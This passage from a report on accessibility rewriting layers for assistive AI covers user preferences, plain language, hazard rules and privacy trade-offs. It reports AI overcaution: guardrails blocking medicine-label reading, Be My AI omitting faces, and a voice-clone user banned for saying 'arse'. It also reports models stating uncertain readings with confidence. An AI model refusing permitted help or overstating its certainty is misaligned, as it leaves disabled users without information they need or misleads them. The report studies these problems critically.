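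Preferences for video descriptions also depend on the video's purpose. *It's Kind of Context Dependent* (Jiang, Jung and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 85 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 15 of them. For how-to videos, people wanted details of the actions and equipment. For short videos on social media, they cared more about the people, their clothes and the setting. One survey respondent did not want descriptions during concerts because they interrupted the songs, so sometimes it is best to give no description. A text rewriter can adjust detail and tone, but other parts of the system would have to pause the video or add tactile output.

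With charts, the reader mattered more than the material. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people to rank four kinds of description:

- how the chart is built, such as its title and axes;
- statistics, such as the highest value;
- overall trends;
- explanations from outside the chart, such as a financial crisis behind a fall in share prices.

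Blind readers generally found statistics and trends most useful, while sighted readers preferred trends and explanations. These rankings did not differ significantly by chart type, topic or difficulty. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers firmly rejected subjective interpretation or outside context. One wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone else's analysis.

A reasonable default for charts is therefore to give the statistics and trends and leave out explanations unless the user asks. Axis details should remain available. Blind readers usually ranked them low but put them first in 101 of 450 rankings, so a rule that always deleted them would often remove what a reader most wanted.

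This should not become a ban on all opinions. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 Be My AI users for *Beyond Visual Perception* and identified its subjective interpretations of fashion choices as a limitation. But one of the Maryland participants wanted the app to suggest a better shirt. Letting users turn advice on or off would serve both preferences, as long as the answer separates what is in the picture from what the model recommends.

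These studies are small, and most rely on what people said they preferred. They are good evidence against a single fixed style, but they can't determine the best default for a product. They also concern only blind and low-vision people, and other disabled users may need almost the opposite rules.

### Plain language for people with cognitive disabilities

People with a learning disability, memory loss or aphasia (a language impairment that often follows a stroke) may hear or see an answer well but struggle to understand it. Developers can adapt guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), and from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has a plain language standard. Both sets of guidance are mainly for people who write and design content, so using them in a rewriting layer extends their purpose.

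W3C (2026) published the current working draft of WCAG 3.0 on 10 September. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* warns that requirements will change or disappear, so developers who use the draft should record which version each rule came from. One requirement in development is to explain idioms and metaphors or provide a clear alternative. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) notes that figurative language can be difficult for autistic people and people reading in a second language.

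W3C's *Clear words*, an older draft that has no authority as a standard, gives more practical detail. It covers common words, definitions, simple tenses, literal language, double negatives, nested clauses and accents on letters. Plain code can apply some of this guidance. For example, a word list can flag "utilize" and suggest "use", a change that the Institute on Community Integration's *Adding Plain Language Standards to the WCAG* also recommends. Code should also preserve accents, because stripping them would turn "résumé" into "resume", which a synthetic voice may pronounce as the verb.

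Most of the other items are wording rules for a language model. For example, "Keep taking these tablets. Only stop if your doctor tells you to" is easier to follow than "Do not stop taking these tablets unless your doctor tells you to", which contains two negative ideas. But simplification can lose meaning, so the layer has to compare the new version with the draft.

ISO's standard is more general. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists its four principles: readers get what they need, find it easily, understand it easily and can use it. Only the third is mainly about wording. The first governs content, and the only sure way to test the fourth is to watch readers try to use an answer.

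ISO's *Plain language* (2023) excludes technical accessibility guidance and refers writers of digital documents to WCAG and the European standard EN 301 549, so a developer needs that technical guidance as well as the plain language standard. ISO has since added a part on legal communication, *Plain language* (2025), and one on science writing for general readers, *Plain language* (2026). The legal part could help with a tenancy letter, where the reader has to understand a right or a deadline and act on it.

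Plain-language guidance can conflict with rules for blind listeners. The Institute on Community Integration's interview recommends clear section headers, but the Be My AI prompt bans titles. Headers help people reading on a screen find the part they want. In speech, a phrase like "First, the dose" can serve the same purpose. Even a format rule may therefore need a setting for each person.

### One draft for three people

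Suppose three people photograph the same ready meal and ask, "How do I heat this?" Under a bold heading, the base model drafts:

"The image shows a curry in a dark green box. Pierce the film in several places and microwave for 4 min at 800 W. Stir, then microwave for another 1–2 min. Do not eat unless piping hot throughout."

| User and settings | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| A blind man in a hurry. Short answers, with colours only on request. | "Pierce the film in several places. Microwave for 4 minutes at 800 watts, stir, then microwave for another 1 to 2 minutes. Do not eat it unless it is piping hot throughout." |
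| A blind woman who lost her sight as an adult. Overview first, full detail and exact colours. | "You microwave this curry twice and stir it in between. First, pierce the film in several places and microwave for 4 minutes at 800 watts. Stir, then microwave for another 1 to 2 minutes. Do not eat it unless it is piping hot throughout. The box is dark green." |
| A man with a learning disability who reads on a screen. Plain language, with each step on its own line. | "1. Make holes in the film in several places. The film is the thin cover over the food. 2. Microwave the food for 4 minutes at 800 watts. 3. Stir the food. 4. Microwave it again for 1 to 2 minutes. 5. Check that the food is very hot all the way through before you eat it." |

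Plain code removes the heading and spells out the units in all three versions. The man in a hurry doesn't get a much shorter answer, because the layer can safely remove only the description of the box. Cutting the final warning would save a few seconds, but he might then eat undercooked food.

The woman asked for exact colours, but "dark green" is the most precise description in the draft. A rewriter that changed it to "emerald" to satisfy her settings would be inventing a detail. If she wants the exact shade, the layer has to run the base model on the image again.

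The plain-language version replaces the idiom "piping hot" and turns "do not eat unless" into something the man can check. It also adds a definition of "film" that is not in the draft. The definition is probably right for a ready meal but would be wrong for camera film, so a developer might allow only definitions from a checked glossary for each subject. If the man's microwave runs at 700 watts, he can understand every step and still not know how long to heat the curry. The layer would then have to query the base model to find out whether the packet gives a heating time for that wattage.

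## Writing the safety rules

Breaking a safety rule can injure someone, while breaking an accessibility rule usually just delays the listener or leaves out a detail. The dangerous sentence may also look harmless. For example, "The road is clear" contains no abuse or violence for a general safety filter to detect.

*GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well general filters handle risks that depend on who is asking. For example, repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark is more dangerous for someone who falls easily. Llama Guard 3, a larger version of the filter that Audo-Sight applies to children's questions, caught only 32.5% of the unsafe replies in the test.

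Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, drew 778 assistance tasks for blind and low-vision people from 417 publications. About a third of the tasks concerned mobility and safety. Hu and colleagues define "red-line failures", which a system must never produce, such as a firm instruction to cross when it cannot assess the kerb or the traffic. They match these failures with signs of uncertainty, such as a blurred photo, a curved packet or two conflicting readings of a number. This is a design framework, and they leave its validation to future work.

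Most of those signs arise before the base model writes its draft, so a text-only layer has no access to them unless another part of the system passes them on. If e is this extra evidence, the formula for the delivered answer becomes

z = L(q, y, e, R(s, t))

The evidence could include a sharpness score for the photo, a confidence value for each number on a label, or a verified list of the person's medicines.

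### Rules for six hazards

A developer could start from the rules below. The rules on roads and medicines largely follow Hu and colleagues. No study has tested the whole set.

| Hazard | Trigger | Required action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance about a road or path | The draft says or implies that the way is clear, or tells the user to cross. | Remove the assurance and the instruction. Keep any hazards the draft names. Say that the system cannot tell whether it is safe. | If the user is on the pavement, suggest waiting, using a crossing with signals or asking someone nearby. Do not tell a person who may be in the road to stop. |
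| Wrong medicine directions | The draft gives a dose, frequency, unit, interaction or warning that neither a clear label reading nor a checked record supports. | Withhold that detail, say which one is missing and ask for another photo. Never fill the gap from the model's memory. | Connect the user to a pharmacist. Do the same if the label and the record disagree. |
| Hazard mentioned last | Something the user could hit, trip over, spill or get burned by appears after the first sentence. | Move it to the front, along with its position. | If the draft gives no position, mention the hazard first anyway and ask the base model where it is. |
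| Advice unsafe for a frail person | The settings or conversation mention falls, frailty or several medicines, and the draft suggests climbing, heavy lifting or a change of medicine. | Name the specific risk once and offer a safer method. | Suggest a helper the user has chosen, or a professional. |
| Reply unsafe for a confused person | The user seems confused about where they are or who is alive, and the draft argues, tests their memory or plays along. | Acknowledge the feeling without confirming or disputing the belief. Offer a familiar topic. | Call the caregiver if the person tries to leave or becomes more distressed. |
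| Talk of self-harm | The user says or hints that they may hurt themselves. | Treat it as urgent. Do not change the subject or start reminiscing. | Connect them to a crisis service or emergency help. |

These rules should override a preference for short answers.

### "The road is clear"

A rewriting layer can enforce much of the road rule without access to the photograph, because it only has to recognise and remove the assurance, but it cannot add a warning about a van that the base model missed.

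Vision models miss many obstacles. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested two general models on street images, 81% of which contained an obstacle. Qwen-VL detected 53% of the obstacles and Gemma-4 detected 78%. These rates make it possible to calculate how often an obstacle was present when a model reported none:

P(obstacle | none reported) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s]

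Here p is the share of images with an obstacle, r is the share of obstacles the model detects, and s is the share of obstacle-free images the model labels correctly (70% for Qwen-VL and 46% for Gemma-4). The result is about 74% for Qwen-VL and 67% for Gemma-4. Obstacles were unusually common in these images, and someone using a cane would probably find many of them. But even if only 10% of views contained an obstacle, Qwen-VL's "none" would be wrong about 7% of the time, far too often for someone stepping into a road.

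Silence can give the same false assurance. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that speak unprompted, includes a navigation prompt for blind users that tells the assistant to stay silent when the path is clear for at least 5 metres. Users would soon learn to take silence as a sign of safety. However, the low-vision model in *Small yet Assistive* (2026) detected only 66% of moving hazards and 5% of changes in level, such as kerbs and stairs. A text rule cannot correct these missed detections, so the product has to tell new users that silence does not mean the way is clear.

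The road rule can also flag harmless sentences such as "The sky is clear" and "The print is clear", so the detector has to check the question as well as the wording. Hu and colleagues recommend a "safe pause" as the fallback under uncertainty, but pausing is only safe on the pavement, and a text-only layer cannot detect whether the user has already stepped off it.

### Medicines from a checked list

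*AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that avoids relying on the model for medical facts. The assistant helps people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias manage calendars and to-do lists. Caregivers maintain a separate record of medicines and allergies, which the assistant can read but not change. When someone asks about their allergies, it builds the answer from that record.

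Three checks run before the assistant changes anything. The first looks for allergy conflicts, breaches of medication policy and requests outside the assistant's role. The second examines individual details, so it can stop someone from adding a food to a list if they are allergic to it. The third checks the complete action just before it changes the database. A final check, the only one that acts on the output, runs on the reply before delivery.

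Four women with mild to moderate dementia, average age 84, tried the assistant. They created a to-do item, added a calendar entry and checked their allergy list. On average, they rated its trustworthiness 4 out of 5 and its competence 4.5. The pilot did not test whether the checks caught dangerous mistakes.

A checked record is a better source for a dose than a language model's memory, but it can be out of date, so a layer could state when the caregiver last confirmed it. If the record lists two tablets and the label on a new packet gives one, the doctor may have changed the prescription, or the camera may have misread the label. The layer can't tell which happened, so it should send the question to a pharmacist. The record also won't include a cold remedy that the person bought this morning.

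### Advice for frail people

Factually correct advice may still be unsuitable for older people. Fan and colleagues identified 50 types of risk by analysing 1,000 posts from an online forum about elder care, 25 incident reports and six earlier studies. The risks fall into five groups: mental well-being, finance, medicine, toxicity (which includes manipulation) and privacy. Their benchmark contains 6,498 requests and 3,906 replies, half of them safe. Language models generated many of the requests from 500 that the researchers wrote.

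A reply counts as safe only if it mentions the risk to an older person and also avoids enabling it. A reply that told someone to wait for help with the ceiling light but didn't mention falls would count as unsafe. Ten models answered 500 of the risky requests. By this strict standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe replies to 89.8%, GPT-5.1 to 56.2% and GPT-4.1 mini to 22.6%. Newer models have since replaced these. Only 13.6% of GPT-5.1's replies failed both requirements, while 30.2% failed one.

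A rewriting layer should always apply the requirement to avoid harm but mention age-related risks more sparingly. A retired electrician with good balance would soon tire of hearing about falls. Fan and colleagues advise treating age as one cue among several and avoiding patronising language.

GrandGuard also provides two possible detectors. After training on GrandGuard data, Llama Guard 3 caught 92.3% of unsafe replies. Another model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught 37.0% by itself and 85.5% with a written policy. A care home could edit that policy without retraining the model. Detection will probably be harder in real conversations, because the test examples came from the same benchmark used to develop the safeguards.

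The GrandGuard agent acts earlier, analysing the request and adding private safety instructions to the base model's prompt. This raised GPT-5.1's share of safe replies from 56.2% to 91.7%, but instructions alone were not enough for gpt-oss-120b, whose share rose only from 28.6% to 47.8%.

Asking the base model to check its own draft may not be enough either, which is a good reason to use a separate detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95.2% of the risky requests as unsafe when that was its only task, but answered only 45.0% of them safely. When the ten models reviewed their own unsafe replies, the best identified the problem in only 40.2% of cases.

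### Confusion and distress

*Think Before You Comfort* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mr. Chan, a 79-year-old retired chef with dementia. He refuses lunch because he believes his mother is at home waiting for him to cook. GPT-4o told him she wasn't waiting, which could distress him further. Kimi K2 told him she was having a nap, which reinforced the delusion. GPT-5 did better by inviting him to talk about cooking with her.

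Jiang and colleagues built an agent for group conversations in Cantonese with people who have cognitive impairment. It plans a reply, writes four versions and delivers the one with the highest score:

score = 3.5 × safety + 4.5 × strategy + 2.0 × empathy

"Strategy" measures how well the reply follows the principles of cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses conversation and activities to support thinking. The selection step acts on the output, but it chooses between drafts instead of editing one.

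Developers should not copy this formula unchanged. If each score runs from 0 to 1 and empathy is equal, an unsafe reply with perfect strategy scores 4.5, while a safe reply with a strategy score of 0.1 scores 3.95. The formula also selects a reply even when all four are unsafe. It would be safer to discard the unsafe replies first, rank the rest and call a person if none remain.

The researchers tested the agent with 35 hand-written probes, five for each of seven risks. To pass, a reply had to avoid the harmful behaviour and take a suitable step to calm or support the person. The full agent passed all 35 probes, compared with 31 without the selection step and 30 for the base model. All five probes that the base model failed involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Without the selection step, the agent passed two of those five.

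This evidence is encouraging but weak. A system that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing five probes in a row, and even 35 straight passes are compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. But the probes exposed a problem that the broader evaluation missed. Two language models graded ordinary sessions, and both gave the base model 10 out of 10 for avoiding harmful behaviour. A general safety score can therefore hide complete failure on a rare but serious hazard.

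The agent took about 129 seconds per turn, compared with 10 for the base model, so this version is too slow for spoken conversation. The agent's reply to Mr. Chan also included stage directions about standing up slowly and lifting the lid of a steamer. A wording rule should remove such directions, because a chatbot can't do these things and a speech synthesiser would read the directions aloud.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC, an assistant that combined a content filter with written protocols. ARC held 473 voice sessions with 80 people aged 65 to 80 over three days. Microsoft's filter screened both the users' words and ARC's replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The protocols were instructions in the system prompt, so they shaped ARC's replies before the filter screened them. For example, ARC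 was instructed to decline requests for medical advice and to warn users against sharing money or personal information.

Viranda and colleagues measured how closely ARC followed its session plans, but did not evaluate these safeguards. In physical wellness sessions, ARC delivered only about 54% of the required elements from established therapies. The share of its turns that strayed from the plan rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. The labels for straying were not very reliable, and an off-plan reply isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, a model might likewise stray from a safety instruction given at the start of a long conversation, so the layer should check every reply.

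| System | Before the answer | On the answer | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Care | Checked records and three checks on actions | Final safety check | Impressions of four users |
| GrandGuard | Agent adds instructions to the prompt | Detectors can classify replies | Ten models on 500 requests, and detectors on labelled examples |
| Dementia-care agent | Plans the reply | Selects one of four versions | 35 safety probes, plus ratings by language models, older people and caregivers |
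| ARC | Written protocols and an input filter | Output filter | User experience and adherence to session plans, but not the safeguards |

The results from these systems support particular triggers and checks. They don't show that a rewriter can repair an unsafe answer, because none of the systems rewrites a finished draft.

### Putting the hazard first

*Focus Where It Counts* (2026) argues that burying safety information can lead low-vision users to make dangerous decisions. Its model describes a crossing and a traffic light before people and cyclists. This order is better than starting with the scenery, but a cyclist heading towards the user should come before the crossing and the light.

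A rewriter can reorder sentences without adding facts, but each sentence has to make sense in its new position. Suppose a draft says, "You are in a corridor with posters on the wall. There is a bin by the lift. Just past it, three steps go down." If the layer moves the last sentence to the front, "it" has nothing to refer to. The rewritten answer should begin, "Three steps go down just past the bin by the lift."

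This approach is too slow for an obstacle directly ahead. *EgoPro-Bench* tells the assistant to speak when an obstacle is within 3 metres. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover that distance in 2.5 seconds, but the first Audo-Sight prototype took almost nine seconds to start speaking. *ForeSightGuide* (2026) gives urgent obstacle avoidance to a fast path planner and leaves slower decisions to the language model. In virtual worlds, *Beyond Scene Description* (2026) uses a safety gate that interrupts speech immediately, while less urgent messages wait for a pause. A rewriting layer should likewise let an urgent alert interrupt it, even mid-sentence.

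Major commercial products lack this kind of interruption, according to a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. The news story *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) says the review also found no reliability cues for individual outputs. With both gaps, a user may hear about a hazard too late and have no indication of whether the description is right.

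### Stating doubt and handing over

A reliability cue has to be about the specific answer, because a general notice that AI can make mistakes does not help someone judge whether the "2" it read on a label is really a "7".

Models do not always mention their uncertainty. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), two models described a chart for a blind reader without expressing any uncertainty. When questioned later, Claude listed points it was unsure about but had stated with great confidence. To catch such cases, the layer needs separate evidence, such as text-recognition output to compare with the base model's reading of a label.

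The answer should identify exactly what is uncertain. For example, if part of a photographed medicine label is unreadable, the answer could be "Take them with food. I can't read the number of tablets," so the user knows what to photograph again. A general warning such as "This answer may contain errors" casts doubt on the whole answer and doesn't tell the user what to do.

If another photo does not help, the layer should hand over to a person who can answer the question. Be My AI's prompt suggests calling a sighted volunteer when the model is unsure. A volunteer can read a blurred number, but a question about whether two medicines are safe together should go to a pharmacist. People may also want human help with navigation. In walking interviews by Puri, Annan and Romero, participants still preferred human help in complex areas, though many were willing to use AI guidance if it proved reliable.

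For self-harm, ARC's protocol was to direct the user to a US crisis line or emergency services and then end the session, which leaves a distressed person to make the call alone. With the user's permission, an assistive system could instead hand them over by placing the call itself and staying connected until someone answers. For a medicine question, it could also pass on the photo so that the user does not have to start again. Either way, it needs a second contact in case nobody picks up.

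### Will users ignore the warnings?

People may stop listening if every answer contains a warning. Blind pedestrians also need to hear traffic, so *InSight* (2026), a mobile navigation assistant, names only the nearest relevant object in each announcement. At its default interval of three seconds, which users can change, a 20-minute walk could still include 400 announcements. The guide-dog robot in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) describes an obstacle only when it comes within a set distance, partly to avoid tiring the listener.

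False alarms give users another reason to stop listening. On its test data, the trained version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 6% of safe replies. If 10 of every 1,000 replies in daily use were unsafe, the detector would catch about nine of them but also flag about 58 safe ones, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be false.

Some evidence favours giving more signals. In the Maryland study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, one participant could not process a lot of information at once, but others wanted to hear about hazards near the object they were looking for. Mobilio, a navigation app from Harvard, guides users continuously with beeps. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that in early tests, people using Mobilio with a cane hit significantly fewer obstacles than people using Google Maps with a cane. The wearable in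 *Multimodal Navigation and Virtual Companion System* delivers 90% of its feedback through touch and reserves sound for urgent reminders and conversation. Beeps and vibrations can guide each step, but repeating "be careful" interrupts users without giving them any direction.

The objection is therefore strong against general disclaimers but much weaker against most of the rules in the hazard table. Moving a hazard to the front or copying a dose from a checked record adds almost no words. Statements of doubt and handovers take time, so the layer should use them when the user can act on them, for example by taking another photo or calling someone.

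The layer should also avoid repeating a warning unless the situation changes or the user is about to rely on the missing fact. A woman asking several questions about one packet of tablets needs to hear only once that the dose is unreadable. But if she later asks how many tablets to take, the layer has to tell her again.

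## Deciding what the layer may remove and who consents

The safety rules above mostly remove claims that the system cannot support, such as an assurance that the road is clear. A layer can also remove true details that the user wants, in order to protect a stranger's privacy, avoid lawsuits against a company or avoid giving offence. The user then loses information for other people's benefit, so a developer has to ask who is at risk and whose permission counts.

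### Be My AI and the missing faces

In 2023, people testing Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, found that it sometimes left faces out of its photo descriptions. According to OpenAI, the pilot began in March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, and by September 16,000 people were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

The Independent's *ChatGPT creator withholds latest AI over fears it's too powerful* reported that Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive with early access to GPT-4's image analysis, used it in a hotel bathroom to tell the shampoo from the shower gel. ID Tech's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported that he was disappointed when the app stopped telling him about people's faces.

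Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* explained that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to become a facial recognition machine. The company also feared that many users would object to it processing information about faces, and that some countries or states might take legal action. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that OpenAI also worried the model might make inappropriate judgements about someone's gender or emotions, or invent a name for a person it did not know.

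The restriction was apparently intermittent. On 8 September, a member of AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, wrote that faces were back. Ten days later, Be My Eyes acknowledged in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's engine might still blur faces or omit facial descriptions. Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, thought the argument had become "a bit irrational" but did not call the anger unjustified.

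The objections were practical. Be My Eyes wrote that without facial descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. The company stressed that the dispute was about basic descriptions and that identifying people raised separate legal questions.

If a component cuts a facial description from the base model's draft, the app could still offer it on request. But if software blurs the face before the model receives the photograph, the draft contains no facial description for the rewriting layer to restore. Someone who hears only "a person in a blue coat" cannot tell whether the app blurred the face or cut the description.

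In July 2024, Be My Eyes (2024) announced that testers' feedback and data had convinced OpenAI to allow fuller facial descriptions. In August 2026, the company's help page still stated that Be My AI could describe pictures with faces in them but could not identify the people or give detailed information about them, and that users in Illinois could not get face descriptions.

The reason is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions are legal, but notes that lawsuits under the act have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars. It says it is being cautious in Illinois to protect the service for users elsewhere.

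The legal risk may have fallen since then. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, reports that the Illinois legislature, the state's Supreme Court and a federal appeals court all sided with defendants in 2023 and 2024, largely for the first time. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms*, the appeals court dismissed a claim because the company could not use the face scan to identify the man who sued. That reasoning seems to favour an app that describes people without identifying them, though a court would look at what the software computes and stores as well as what it tells the user. The help page calls the act 15 years old, so Be My Eyes probably wrote its explanation before the ruling. A blind person in Chicago still can't get a description that is available in Indiana.

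### Describing, guessing and naming

"A person with short grey hair is smiling at you" describes a face, while "Your neighbour Anna is smiling at you" identifies someone, which requires a link between the face and a name. The link might be a photo that Anna has agreed to let the app store or, for a celebrity, the base model's memory. Guesses about race, gender, age or mood fall between description and identification, and they can be wrong even when the model detects every feature correctly.

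Names can also come from text. If Anna is wearing a name badge, reading it aloud is no different from reading a shop sign. But a text-only layer that receives "This is Anna" cannot determine whether the name came from the badge or the face. The base model would have to include each name's source in the extra evidence e. Without that information, a ban on naming people would also stop the app from reading badges and photo captions.

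Facebook faced similar choices when it launched automatic image descriptions in 2016. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs its policy from public statements. Facebook started with the 200 concepts that human annotators most often identified in photographs, then removed 103. It cut some because they concerned identity, such as "woman", or were vague, such as "young", and others because they were hard for software to learn. It required about 80% confidence before showing most of the remaining concepts, and up to 98% for the most sensitive.

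A high confidence threshold reduces errors but doesn't ensure that a label is appropriate. A gender label with 98% confidence may still contradict how the person identifies. The short list also produced descriptions with little meaning. An artist got "Ten people, car" after running the tool on a photograph of President Kennedy in his car just before the assassination.

The Cooper Hewitt design museum, by contrast, had a general rule of sharing whatever a sighted person could see. When describing people, it usually mentioned skin tone, clothes and hair, and named race or gender only under certain conditions. Hanley and colleagues discuss an earlier interview study in which 24 of 25 participants thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance without presuming identity.

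This is a good default for a rewriting layer, which can easily change "a woman with long hair" to "a person with long hair". But listeners may read too much into the few details that remain. If the answer is only "a person with red nail polish", many will infer a gender from the polish. Some visible details, such as a wheelchair, are also important in one photo and irrelevant in another.

### The case against removal

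In its August 2026 report by Hanuschock and Silverman, the American Foundation for the Blind recommends: "Do not censor content in visual descriptions or captions without the user's consent." The report's survey did not measure how many users agree. The report instead quotes individual comments in support, including one from a sighted person with a physical disability who wanted descriptions of virtually any photo, without refusals over adult content. The recommendation therefore rests mainly on a principle of equal access.

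*Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) develops that principle from disability scholarship, arguing that companies' guardrails may withhold information that blind people need, such as who is present or what in a private space could pose a risk. Sighted people get much of this by looking. Hanley and colleagues likewise suggest that it could be paternalistic to withhold every visual clue to gender because a blind person might draw the wrong conclusion. Sighted people see these clues and sometimes draw the wrong conclusion too.

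A refusal can also be dangerous. In *Native Speakers*, Lamb (2026) describes a blind woman who wanted AI to read the labels on her husband's medicine bottles, which were piling up, but safety guardrails blocked her. Lamb argues that the refusal is the real safety risk. That is too strong as a general rule, since misread labels can injure people, and Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on its app for medicines. But the woman could have started sorting the bottles if the system had read the clearly printed names and withheld only the doses it could not confirm.

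Removing information can undermine the privacy it is supposed to protect. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people about privacy and generative AI. One woman, who does not post pictures of her child, asked an app whether a photo showed a child before sharing it. A man checked that his apartment number was not visible. A layer that refused to mention children or addresses would have made both of them more likely to reveal what they wanted to keep private.

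### The case for removal

Equal access is a stronger argument for describing strangers than for naming them. A sighted passenger can see that the woman opposite has grey hair and looks tired, but can't learn her name by looking. Smart glasses that named everyone in the carriage would give the wearer a power that sighted people don't have. An app also has no reliable way to check that a user is blind, so a stalker could claim to be blind and use the feature.

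Sighted people do recognise their friends, though, so the principle supports naming people the user knows. Facebook eventually let people opt in to face recognition, and its descriptions could then name them. Hanley and colleagues warn that even with opt-in, someone who dislikes face recognition may feel unable to refuse a blind friend. A young child cannot give meaningful permission, so a parent would have to decide whether to store the child's face. An ordinary description, such as "a small child is running towards you", needs no stored face and may be urgent.

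Bystanders may also object to a company receiving their picture, and many disabled people would sympathise. When Hanuschock and Silverman asked about reading sensitive information, 60% of users of AI descriptions preferred AI to a human reader if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users preferred AI if the tool shared the images with a technology company. Removing a face from the answer does not address this concern, because the photograph has already left the phone.

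To prevent collection, private details have to be hidden before the image reaches the assistant. Stony Brook University's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) describes FiG-Priv, a system that covers high-risk details in an image with black squares so the assistant doesn't receive them. On a bank statement, it would hide the account number but leave the type of form and the customer service number. It wouldn't help someone who needs to hear the account number. To read that number aloud without sending it off the phone, the app would need a model that runs on the phone.

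Errors about people are another reason for restraint. Xie and colleagues found that Be My AI misinterpreted people's identities and social situations. A blind person who repeats such a mistake could embarrass themselves or insult a friend. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes a man who found that AI descriptions of his hair colour and expressions did not match his own understanding of them. He said this could make a person feel insecure. Psychologists quoted there worry that AI judgements of beauty could contribute to anxiety and depression. These are reasons to leave out unrequested judgements of beauty and to present guesses as guesses, but they do not justify withholding all description of a face.

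The Foundation's recommendation works well when the user is the only person at risk. An adult can agree to hear swearing, a description of nudity or an unflattering account of their own face, but they cannot consent for the stranger across the carriage, so the recommendation needs an exception for bystanders. Tang and colleagues call for policies that accommodate privacy and bystanders' interests along with accessibility, which would allow one.

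### Swear words in captions

When captioning software replaces a swear word with asterisks, hearing people still hear the word, so the masking affects only those who depend on the text. One respondent in the Foundation's survey wrote, "Do not censor captioning, even in media whose audience may include children." A sensible rule is for captions to match the audio, printing a swear word if it is audible and showing a bleep if the broadcaster has bleeped it.

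Masking offensive language can hide information the user needs. If a colleague insults a deaf employee in a meeting, the employee may need the exact word to decide how to respond or whether to make a complaint, but "you ****" could be a mild insult or a slur.

The best argument for intervening is that the recogniser may be wrong. One respondent was distressed when captions at work showed a coworker using a racist slur that the coworker had not said. Because slurs are rare in most meetings, even a small error rate can make many of the printed ones false. If people say a particular slur once in a million words and the recogniser wrongly prints it twice, two of the three slurs on screen are mistakes.

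Asterisks would not have cleared the coworker, since readers would probably assume she had said something terrible. A better rule is to print "[unclear]" whenever the recogniser has low confidence in a word, whether or not the word is offensive, and let the reader open the recogniser's best guess. This won't catch errors that the recogniser makes with high confidence.

Tang and colleagues report that captioning systems remove stuttering by default, but many people who stutter would like the option of verbatim captions. Both the speaker's and the reader's consent might matter here. Speakers may want their pauses and repetitions to appear because these are part of how they talk, while deaf readers may find cleaner text easier to follow. The layer could keep the verbatim transcript, let the speaker choose which version others see first, and label any shortened version so that the reader can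 open the full one.

### When the layer edits the user's own speech

A filter on a communication aid changes what the disabled person can say to others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025) quotes an MIT Technology Review story about Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neuron disease. She types sentences, and an ElevenLabs clone of her old voice speaks them. According to Vice's *Disabled Woman Banned From AI Voice Clone for Making It Say Arse*, the company warned her over sentences such as "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!" A representative told her the company would dismiss the warning, but it banned her the next day and later restored her account.

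ElevenLabs told MIT Technology Review that it had no specific ban on swearing and had probably taken her remark for a threat. Jules Rodriguez, an American with the same disease, uses the same technology to perform comedy with much stronger language and had received no warnings. One mistaken ban does not establish an error rate, and the company suspended an account rather than rewriting a sentence. But the case shows how much harm a false alarm can do when someone relies on the filtered text to speak.

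Companies have good reasons to police voice clones, because criminals can use them for fraud and threats. A provider could have a person review a suspicious account before suspending it, and leave an ordinary synthetic voice available during the review. Esser would then still have been able to speak, even if she temporarily lost the sound of her own voice.

For everyday conversation, a communication aid should speak exactly what the user typed. A filter on sexual words could stop someone from telling a nurse where it hurts or from reporting abuse. Word prediction differs a little because the software proposes the words. A user may reasonably ask it not to suggest swear words, as long as they can still type them.

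Rewriting needs similar care. An aid that expands "water now" into "Could I please have some water?" makes the speaker more polite than they chose to be. Some people want this kind of help. One of the 27 communication-aid users in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey hoped that AI would translate complex ideas into accessible language while staying true to the user's way of thinking. The aid should therefore show or read the new wording to the user privately before speaking it, and let them send the original with one touch.

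### Filters that misread disability

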